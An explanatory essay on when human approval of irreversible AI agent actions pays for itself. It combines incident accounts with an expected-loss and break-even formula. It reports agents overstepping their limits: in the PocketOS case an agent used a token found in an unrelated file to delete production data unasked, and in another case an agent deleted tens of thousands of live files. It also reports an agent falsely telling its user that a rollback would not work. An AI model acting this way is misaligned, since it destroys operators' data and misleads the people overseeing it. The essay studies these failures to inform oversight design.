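# The Economics of Human Review for Irreversible Actions by AI Agents

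## What an approval gate does and how agents are supervised now

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, call outside services and send messages. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers and move money, and some of the agents' actions are irreversible. The usual precaution is an approval gate, where the agent stops until a person allows or refuses its proposed action. Each stop takes someone's time and delays the work, so an organisation has to choose which actions justify one. That choice depends mostly on costs and probabilities, and a deletion in April 2026 illustrates most of the factors involved.

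### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

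The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the delete command and the volume's identification number. Nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups were also lost because Railway stored them inside the volume.

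Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore itself was three months old. On the Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

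Railway restored the data on Sunday, too late to help the rental firms on Saturday. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team had restored it thirty minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies in case a data centre fails, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

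An approval request could have stopped this in two places. The first was the editor. At the time, Cursor had a setting called Ask Every Time that required approval for every command, according to a reply in the user-forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*. Neither Crane nor Railway says which setting PocketOS used. With Ask Every Time on, somebody would have seen a request to delete storage in the middle of a job about login details, which was odd enough to refuse. But the request identified the volume only by a string of characters, and nothing in it showed that the volume held production data, so a reviewer who took it for a staging volume might well have approved the deletion.

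PocketOS did have written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Those were instructions to a model, and nothing enforced them. (Crane makes much of the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model will produce an explanation when someone demands one, and that text is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.)

The second place was Railway itself. Its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, but a message to the owner's phone would require a person to approve the deletion. A gate at the provider also has a large advantage over one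 in the editor because it catches the request regardless of which program sent it or where the token came from.

Railway instead extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026), which makes them reversible without requiring approval. It does gate some other deletions. According to its documentation, the command for deleting files from a volume will not run for an AI agent, so a human has to run it. When Prisma's database software detects an agent, it blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents.

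### Which actions are irreversible

The unit of analysis here is the tool call, a single use of a tool by an agent, such as one command, one request to a service, or one message. The PocketOS deletion was one tool call. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost about as much as the damage it did.

That definition is hard to apply because the same action can fall on either side of it, depending on the provider's safeguards. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, with no grace period. PocketOS made the same kind of deletion and got everything back. Later a third customer, who had wiped a database with a command inside the database itself, asked for the same recovery.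 The loss looks the same to the customer, but the reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, which is an event in its own infrastructure.

So an organisation can't sort its agents' actions by names such as "delete" and "edit". It has to find out, for each system, who holds a copy of the data and how quickly they can produce it, preferably before it needs that copy. PocketOS learned on Sunday that its data had been recoverable since Friday. Recovering data is also only part of undoing an action, because it doesn't reverse the disruption to a rental firm's business on Saturday morning.

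### Before, during and after

A person can supervise an agent before, during or after its actions. In approval, the agent proposes an action and waits, proceeding only if a person agrees. In monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In checking, someone reads the logs afterwards or compares the files with an earlier version.

Checking an agent's work afterwards causes no delay and suits work that someone can reverse. A developer who dislikes an agent's edit can restore the old version and lose only a few minutes. When the damage is irreversible, a later check comes too late to prevent it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season and months of editing work. An inspection the next morning could have discovered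 the loss and might have prevented a second such accident, but it would not have saved that season.

Monitoring can prevent an irreversible loss only if the harm unfolds slowly enough for a person to notice and react, and often it doesn't. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching and ready to stop the agent might have saved a good part of them. The PocketOS deletion was a single request, which no one could interrupt once the agent had sent it. A person monitoring that agent could have stepped in earlier, when it began searching unrelated files for a token. Monitoring therefore works on sequences of actions whose early steps give some warning of the later ones. When one call does all the damage, a person can dependably step in only before the agent makes it.

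### What Anthropic found about supervision in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much of this supervision takes place, using data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions. The second is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions.

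In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The last figure, 0.8%, matters most for an approval gate. It means that about one call in 125 is irreversible, so a person who approved every call would spend 124 of every 125 decisions on actions that someone could reverse. Even the irreversible calls are usually harmless, since most emails to customers, for example, are fine. The share of actions that would do serious unintended damage must therefore be much smaller than 0.8%.

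All three percentages are uncertain. A Claude model made the classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they validated the method against internal data where they could. In those checks, the model was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser condition than an approval gate, so the 73% does not mean that a person approved 73% of the calls. On the other hand, the figures may miss some human review, because customers may check an agent's output at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the calls that looked riskiest were probably security tests with nothing real at stake.

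The study also covers only one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files, and file edits are easy to reverse. A firm whose agents mostly write to customers or issue refunds should expect an irreversible share well above 0.8%, and would do better to measure its own share than to rely on this figure.

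Humans supervised agents less on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

In the Claude Code data, more experienced users let the agent run without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning that the agent never stopped to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent on 5% of turns, and experienced users on about 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action in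 advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

That reading is plausible, and the approach is probably sensible for ordinary coding, but it is less reassuring as protection against irreversible loss. In Anthropic's table of why people interrupt, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons listed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, roughly five times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

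Agents also pause on their own. Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses are useful when they come at the right moment, but they depend on the model detecting that something is doubtful. The agent at PocketOS did not pause, even though it had good reason to.

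Anthropic concludes that requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its data support this conclusion, since most of the actions people would have to approve are harmless and reversible. The data don't settle whether to require approval for the 0.8% that are irreversible. The 73% figure is an average over all calls, so it doesn't show how many of the irreversible ones had human oversight.

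### The defaults have moved since

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so new users were approving actions partly because the product required it. Current versions start interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. The older behaviour is still available as Manual mode, which asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

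Cursor made the same move five weeks after the PocketOS deletion. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company deprecated Ask Every Time on 22 May 2026 and a week later made an automated reviewer its recommended default. Users can still get the old behaviour by keeping the list of pre-approved commands empty. Cursor's cloud agents run on separate machines and never ask for approval. This protects the developer's laptop, but a separate machine would not by itself protect another company's database from a request that carries a valid token.

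OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still sends approval requests to the user by default, with an AI reviewer as an option. Codex can ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox (an area with limited access to files and the network), or never. The data company Snowflake has a setting that turns off approvals for every tool call. Snowflake's *Permission modes* states that the agent can still make destructive changes under this setting, without telling the user first.

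These settings mostly sort actions by where they run or whether they appear on a list, not by whether they can be undone, which the organisation that owns the data is best placed to know. Fewer actions now get human approval by default, so a company that wants a person to approve irreversible actions before they run increasingly has to add that step deliberately and justify the expense.

Every action sent to an approval gate takes up a reviewer's time and leaves the agent idle while it waits. The review prevents harm only in the rare case where the proposed action is harmful and the reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer approves a harmful action, the organisation bears both the cost of the review and the loss. The economic question is whether the damage reviewers prevent is worth the cost of reviewing every action.

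## Estimating what an unreviewed action could cost

The expected loss from an unreviewed action is the average amount it costs the organisation, calculated by multiplying the harmful-action rate, p, by the loss, L. The harmful-action rate is the share of proposed actions that would do serious unintended damage if the agent carried them out. The loss is the average cost of one harmful action that goes ahead. Both numbers vary greatly between kinds of action, so the estimate starts with a list of those kinds.

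### Sorting actions by the cost of undoing them

The list should cover what the agent can do, which is usually more than it has done so far. Crane would have left volume deletion off a list for PocketOS because he did not know the token allowed it. Going through every credential the agent can reach and writing down what each one permits avoids this problem.

For each action, somebody then has to work out what undoing it would cost in the system where it happens.

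| Action | Cheap to undo | Costly or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | In a repository that keeps every saved version | In storage that keeps only the current version |
| Resetting code to an earlier state | When the repository holds all recent work | When some work exists only in the files being reset |
| Publishing code | To the team's private repository | To a public site, where strangers can copy it |
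| Emptying a database | When it is a disposable test copy | When it is the live one and has no recent backup |
| Sending an email | While it waits in the outbox | Once a customer has it |
| Paying an invoice | While the payment is only scheduled | Once the recipient has the money |

The command alone can be a poor guide to the damage an action could do. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 accident in which a developer let an agent work directly on the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties before use, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables. With a real scratch database, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. The developer recovered most of the data from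 backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

Some automated reviewers already take an action's context into account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the reviewing model checks whether a repository contains unsaved work before deciding whether to allow a command that could discard that work. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination.

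Backups can't undo emails or payments. A company can send a correction or ask for its money back, but the outcome depends on the recipient. An overpaid supplier will probably deduct the excess from the next invoice, but a fraudster won't return the money. Reading data can also be irreversible, because information shown to the wrong person can't be taken back, even though the database is unchanged. When Anthropic had Claude score the risk of tool calls on its API from 1 to 10, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications.

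A scale like that is a reasonable way to start sorting actions. Anthropic used another to grade Claude Code sessions, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scored 10. But such scores only rank actions. A 10 could easily be a thousand times as expensive as a 7, so at least the highest-scoring actions need cost estimates in money.

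### Putting a price on one harmful action

A hypothetical company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day. After sorting these actions, the company finds that 80 are irreversible, the same 0.8% share that Anthropic found in its API traffic.

The loss from a harmful action can include downtime, repair labour, data that nobody can recover, and harm to customers. These overlap, and it is easy to count the same money twice. A booking that disappears during an outage, for instance, could appear under three of the four headings. The company avoids this by using only two lines:

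- 30 hours of downtime at $1,200 an hour, which covers its own lost sales and what the outage costs its customers: $36,000
- 140 staff hours at $100 an hour, which covers repairing systems and re-creating records that nobody could restore: $14,000

That makes L $50,000, averaged over all 80 daily actions. A company with good records would do better to estimate L separately for each group of actions, since a mistaken email usually costs far less than a wiped database.

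Suppose also that one irreversible action in 2,000 is harmful. The expected loss is then

p × L = 1/2,000 × $50,000 = $25 per action,

or $2,000 a day for 80 actions. The company never receives a bill for $25, of course. At 80 actions a day it takes 25 days to reach 2,000, so on average it pays nothing for more than three weeks and then loses $50,000. Over a year that comes to about 15 accidents and $730,000.

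### What four accidents cost

A company that has never had such an accident has to estimate L from outside evidence. Public cases are useful, though none gives a full account of the losses and the first reports are often wrong.

Downtime makes up 72% of L in the example, so L depends heavily on the value of an hour of downtime. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage that the Financial Times later attributed to its coding agent, Kiro. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's sources described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the agent make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions,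 and that no customer had enquired about it. It also denied the newspaper's report that a second event had affected AWS.

At $1,200 an hour, 13 hours would cost $15,600. If Amazon is right, though, customers barely noticed, and the true figure for them may be close to zero. Amazon has an obvious interest in describing the outage as small. Still, its reply names the service that failed, and neither account mentions any lost customer data. The length of an outage tells you little about its cost until you know what people were using the system for. (Amazon did afterwards make peer review mandatory for production access, so it evidently thought a repeat was worth some reviewers' time.)

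Early reports can also treat recoverable data as lost. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. An estimate of L based on the agent's answer would have counted the whole database as lost, when the incident only gave Lemkin a scare and took some of his time, so an agent's own damage report is no basis for estimating L.

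The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 should have been reversible, but the safeguard was deleted too. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the developer's reconstruction. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a copy of a project for testing changes. The existing script could not do it, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

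The developer used Git, which stores earlier versions of files and would normally make deletions easy to undo, but the script also damaged the folder inside the project where Git kept those versions. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. PocketOS's backups had the same weakness, since Railway stored them inside the volume they protected. The account of the developer's loss comes from their Reddit post, since deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed its scale.

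The television season that Tom's Hardware described in October 2026 was not lost to an agent accident. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet first reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the edited episodes of *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before the premiere. Editors had no backup and had to redo every episode, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error, a failed backup and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, and the premiere moved to 2027.

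So the case is worthless as evidence of how often agents err, but it is still good evidence about L, because re-editing a season costs the same whoever deleted the first version. Most companies have years of records of human mistakes, such as outages, misdirected emails and payments to the wrong account, and can use them to estimate most of L before an agent has done anything wrong. These estimates may be somewhat low, since a person deleting files by hand would probably have noticed a problem well before the 48,000th file.

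### Estimating p before anything has gone wrong

Human records are much less useful for estimating p, because an agent makes different mistakes from a person doing the same job. The company needs evidence from its own agents, and at first that evidence may include only actions that went well.

A clean record still sets a limit on p. If each action has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that n actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the p that solves

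(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After zero failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

In a 30-day month the example company's agents take 2,400 irreversible actions. If none does any harm, the upper limit on p is 3/2,400, or 0.00125, so the expected loss could still be as high as $62.50 per action, or $5,000 a day. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the company has about a 30% chance of getting through any given month without an accident, even though its expected loss is $2,000 a day.

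The limit comes down only as fast as clean actions accumulate:

| Clean record | Irreversible actions | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,400 | 0.00125 | $62.50 |
| 75 days | 6,000 | 0.0005 | $25.00 |
| 1 year | 29,200 | 0.0001 | $5.14 |
| 5 years | 146,000 | 0.00002 | $1.03 |

The upper limit is cautious, so a best guess would be lower. One simple way to get a best guess is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. After 2,400 clean actions, it gives a probability of harm of 1/2,402, or about $21 per action. If the company would make the same decision at $21 as at $62.50, it has enough data. If the decision would change between those figures, the company should collect more. If one of the 2,400 actions turns out to be harmful, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or $99 per action.

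It is easy to get n wrong, nearly always by making it too large. The worst mistake is to count every action. Of the 300,000 actions the company's agents take each month, 297,600 are reversible ones, like file edits, and a flawless record of editing files is very weak evidence of how an agent handles payments. Including them would give 3/300,000 and lower the upper limit on the expected loss to 50 cents.

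Actions in the same job aren't independent either. The developer who lost 48,218 files had given the agent eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went fine, according to InternetUA. A single mistake in one script caused all the deletions, so the task is a better unit to count than the file. Ten tasks without a failure are still very weak evidence, because the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate per task (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few tasks).

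A new model, a new tool or wider permissions also make an agent's past record weaker evidence, because the agent has changed. How much of the record to keep is a matter of judgement. Discarding it after every minor update would mean never learning from it, but a year without incidents under the previous model should count for less than one under the current model.

A record with no reported accidents is also reliable only if someone would have noticed the harm. An agent that sends customers wrong information may produce no complaint for weeks. Properly checking a random sample of past irreversible actions is tedious, but it is the only way to know whether accidents went unreported.

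A company that can't wait years for evidence can run its agents on copies of its systems, with dummy payments and fictitious customers, and count the actions that would have been harmful. The test tasks have to resemble the real ones. If the company already has an approval gate, the harmful proposals that reviewers refused also count towards p, even though they caused no damage.

### Why press reports cannot supply p

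It would be much easier to look up p than to measure it. The most systematic count so far is by two researchers at the data-security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a Claude model and then reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system had harmed an organisation without any attacker being involved. Their breakdown has 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services, 23 of silently corrupted data and 19 of financial loss. Another 81 involved excessive access or exposed data. (These add up to 218, so either some cases appear under more than one heading or the breakdown covers a wider set than the 188.)

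None of this gives an accident rate, because nobody knows how many actions agents took over the same period. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from that December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use of agents could increase the number of reported cases even if each agent became safer, and so could greater press interest even if accidents didn't increase.

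Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls contained about 8,000 irreversible ones. If one in 2,000 of those were harmful, the sample would contain four harmful actions, and it covers only a fraction of one provider's traffic. By comparison, 65 public deletions in almost three years is very few. Either the true rate is far below 1 in 2,000 for most agents, or the great majority of accidents never become public. Halamish and Tokarev believe that under-reporting is likely, at least for exposed data and excessive permissions, since companies often have no reason to disclose a mistake they have quietly fixed. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, but the point seems right. Probably both explanations are partly true, and the reports don't show how much each contributes.

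Individual entries are unreliable too. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some of its recent data, although Railway had restored it. They also attribute the AWS outages to AI tools without mentioning Amazon's denial. A count that ended in mid-October 2026 would have wrongly included the deletion of a Swedish television season, because a person deleted it.

Percentages from the companies that make agents need the same care. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the Claude Code sessions it examined under manual approval contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, so the sample consists of suspicious cases. Using 6.3% as p would put the example company's expected loss at $3,150 per action, 126 times its original figure.

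### Large losses and bankruptcy

L is an average, and averages of losses tend to depend on a few very large ones. The example company's $50,000 could come from accidents that all cost about $50,000. It could equally come from a mix like this one:

| Share of harmful actions | Cost of each | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 9% | $100,000 | $9,000 |
| 1% | $3,200,000 | $32,000 |

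Here one accident in a hundred accounts for 64% of the average. With about 15 accidents a year, the company has an 86% chance of going a year without one of the $3.2 million losses. Using only that year's records, it would estimate L at about $18,000 and the expected loss per action at $9 instead of $25, which is too low by almost a factor of three even though the arithmetic is correct.

Statisticians call losses spread out like this heavy-tailed. The reported losses vary widely even within one narrow type of case. Among the runaway bills that Halamish and Tokarev describe, one agent stuck in a loop spent $4,200 in three hours, while three other loops cost $47,000 each. The largest losses are usually missing from a company's own records, so it has to estimate them by working out the worst use of each credential and what that would cost. These estimates will be rough, but leaving out the worst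 case treats its cost as zero, which is less accurate than almost any guess.

The average has another problem if the company can't survive the largest loss. Suppose losing $2 million at once would bankrupt it. With the mix above, it has a 14% chance of a $3.2 million loss in any one year and a 52% chance within five years. A company whose accidents all cost $50,000 would have the same L and the same expected loss of $25 per action and $730,000 per year, but practically no risk of bankruptcy. The average is a good guide only if the company stays in business long enough for good years to offset bad ones.

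Such a company needs a second test besides the average, such as a maximum yearly chance of a ruinous loss. One in 1,000 would be a fairly ordinary choice. But no company could show from its track record that it meets that limit, because by the rule of three, doing so would take 3,000 years without a ruinous loss.

The company therefore has to reduce the largest possible loss directly, by capping what an agent can pay out, giving it a token that can't delete storage, or keeping a copy of the data that the agent can't reach. These limits hold however often the agent makes mistakes, so the company can rely on them without knowing the error rate.

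## Calculating when human review pays for itself

Payment caps and restricted tokens guard against losses a company couldn't survive. Within those limits, the company can rely on averages, so a person should approve an action beforehand if the approval prevents more loss on average than it costs.

### Building the formula

The crudest test compares the review cost, c, with the expected loss from an unreviewed action. Review if

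c < p × L.

At the example company, a reviewer whose time costs $100 an hour spends three minutes on each request, which comes to $5. The delay costs another $1, though it would cost more if requests had to queue. So c is $6 per action, the expected loss is $25, and review appears to pay for itself. For its 80 irreversible actions, the company would spend $480 a day to avoid an expected loss of $2,000.

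That is only true if the reviewer refuses every harmful action. A reviewer with a catch rate of d misses a share 1 − d of them, so a reviewed action still has an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of d × p × L. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves the company $12.50 per action instead of $25.

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. After a false refusal, somebody has to find out that nothing was wrong with the request, then resend it or do the job by hand. If this work costs w and reviewers refuse a share f of harmless actions, which make up 1 − p of the total, false refusals add (1 − p) × f × w to the average cost of a review.

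That covers everything that can happen to an action:

| | No review | Reviewer allows it | Reviewer refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | L | c + L | c |
| Harmless action | 0 | c | c + w |

Weighting each outcome by its probability, an unreviewed action costs pL on average and a reviewed one costs c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fw. Review is cheaper when

dpL > c + (1 − p)fw.

The left side is the loss that review prevents and the right side is what review costs. Dividing both sides by pL gives the break-even catch rate, the lowest catch rate at which review pays:

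d = [c + (1 − p)fw] / pL.

Suppose the company's reviewers refuse 1% of harmless actions and each false refusal costs $40. That adds $0.40 to the average cost of a review, so the break-even catch rate is $6.40 / $25, or about 25.6%.

Counting accidents gives the same answer. One action in 2,000 causes an accident that costs $50,000, and reviewing 2,000 actions costs about $12,800. For review to pay for itself, reviewers therefore have to stop at least 12,800 / 50,000, or 25.6%, of the accidents.

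A quarter sounds like a low bar, but two catch rates that researchers have measured, 13.6% and 39.4%, fall on either side of it. Over 80 actions a day they lead to opposite results:

| Catch rate | Loss prevented per day | Cost of review per day | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $272 | $512 | −$240 |
| 25.6% | $512 | $512 | $0 |
| 39.4% | $788 | $512 | +$276 |
| 100% | $2,000 | $512 | +$1,488 |

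At a 13.6% catch rate, the company would be about $88,000 a year worse off than with no gate. Its managers might well not notice, because the gate would still stop about two of the 15 accidents a year, which cost $50,000 each, and people would remember those two.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for human review of fields that software has read from financial documents. If q is the probability that a field is correct and r is the probability that an error remains after review, review pays when q < 1 − r − c/L. Substituting 1 − p for q and p(1 − d) for r gives dpL > c, which is the rule above without false refusals. The paper lists errors introduced by reviewers among the complications its model omits.

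### How the answer moves

Changing one figure at a time shows how sensitive the break-even point is.

| Change to the example | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.6% |
| One action in 500 is harmful | 6.4% |
| One action in 5,000 is harmful | 64% |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | 128% |
| A harmful action costs $100,000 | 12.8% |
| A harmful action costs $10,000 | 128% |
| A review takes 30 seconds | 8.9% |
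| A review takes 10 minutes | 72% |
| Reviewers refuse 10% of harmless actions | 40% |

A figure above 100% means that even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the accidents. With the company's other figures unchanged, this happens when fewer than about one action in 7,800 is harmful. As an agent gets safer, its reviewers have to catch a larger share of the harmful actions to justify their pay, because they look at more harmless requests for every harmful one.

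By the same arithmetic, no company should require human approval for every action. If an unwanted file edit costs $10 to undo, even a perfect reviewer would save money only if the agent got more than 60% of its edits wrong. Reviewing the company's other 9,920 daily actions would cost more than $63,000 a day.

A company can make an expensive gate cost less by shortening reviews, but it then needs to measure the catch rate again. A reviewer who catches 39.4% of harmful actions can spend up to about five minutes on each request before review starts to lose money, and one who catches 13.6% can spend up to 72 seconds. The review cost c and the catch rate d are linked, because a person who reads for 72 seconds instead of three minutes will probably miss more. Without a new measurement, the company may lose more in accidents than it saves on reviews.

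Refusing more requests tends to raise both the catch rate and the number of false refusals. A reviewer who refused every request would catch every harmful action, but would cost the company about $21 more per action than having no gate. If reviewers refused only 10% of harmless actions, the break-even catch rate would still be 40%, and the gate with a 39.4% catch rate would lose about $12 a day. Even at the original 1%, reviewers would block about 50 harmless actions for each harmful one they caught, which is tolerable only because a false refusal costs $40 and an accident costs $50,000.

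If the company doesn't know p, it can still estimate the expected loss. After 30 days without a harmful action, its best guess was $21 per action and its upper limit was $62.50, which put the break-even catch rate at 31% and 10%. If its reviewers catch 39.4% of harmful actions, review pays at both estimates, and the company can keep the gate without waiting for more data. If they catch 13.6%, review pays only at the upper limit, so the company needs more evidence. After about 293 days with no harmful proposals, whether approved or refused, even the upper limit would fall below the $6.40 cost of reviewing an action, and no reviewer could be worth the money.

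An error in L matters as much as an error in p, because the result depends almost entirely on their product. In a year without an accident, the company whose average loss depends on rare $3.2 million accidents would estimate the expected loss at about $9 per action and the break-even catch rate at about 70%. It would then remove a gate that was actually earning $276 a day.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch large accidents as small ones. If the 1% of accidents that cost $3.2 million each cause 64% of the loss, a reviewer who caught all the others would have a 99% catch rate but prevent only 36% of the loss. When losses vary this much, d should be the share of the loss that reviewers prevent rather than the share of accidents they catch.

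A review gate can pay for itself on average and still leave a substantial chance of a ruinous loss. Catching 39.4% of harmful actions of every size would lower the company's yearly chance of a $3.2 million loss from 14% to between 8% and 9%, so the company would still need the caps.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers worked through this problem decades ago, with defective parts in place of harmful actions. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the best-known answer in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule, which compares the share of defective parts with the ratio k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ is the cost of repairing the finished product if that part is bad. The factory should inspect every part if the defect rate is above the ratio, and none if it is below.

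Under this rule, the cheapest choice is to inspect either all the parts or none of them. Each inspection saves p × k₂ − k₁ on average, and that amount is the same for every part when the parts are identical.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set containing 60 of them. In another example, paperwork passed between areas of a department store. Checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 1 in 2,000 transactions contained a mistake. One in 1,000 did, so the store should have checked them all.

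For the company with the agents, k₁/k₂ is $6 / $50,000, or about 1 in 8,300. One action in 2,000 is harmful, which is above that ratio, so under Deming's rule the company should review all 80. But the rule assumes that inspectors find every defect they look at, which is easier with a circuit on a test bench than with a database command. Adjusting for missed errors and false refusals raises the ratio to about 1 in 1,060 if reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, in which case the company should review nothing. If they catch 39.4%, the ratio is about 1 in 3,080, and the company should still review everything.

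The rule also assumes a stable process. Papadakis, an inspection specialist who tested it against manufacturing cases in 1985, calls it critical that the factory monitor the process continuously with control charts and keep any batch made while the process was out of control from reaching the inspection point. A new model or tool can change an agent's error rate overnight. A decision to review nothing is then out of date, but the average error rate in the company's records won't show the change for months.

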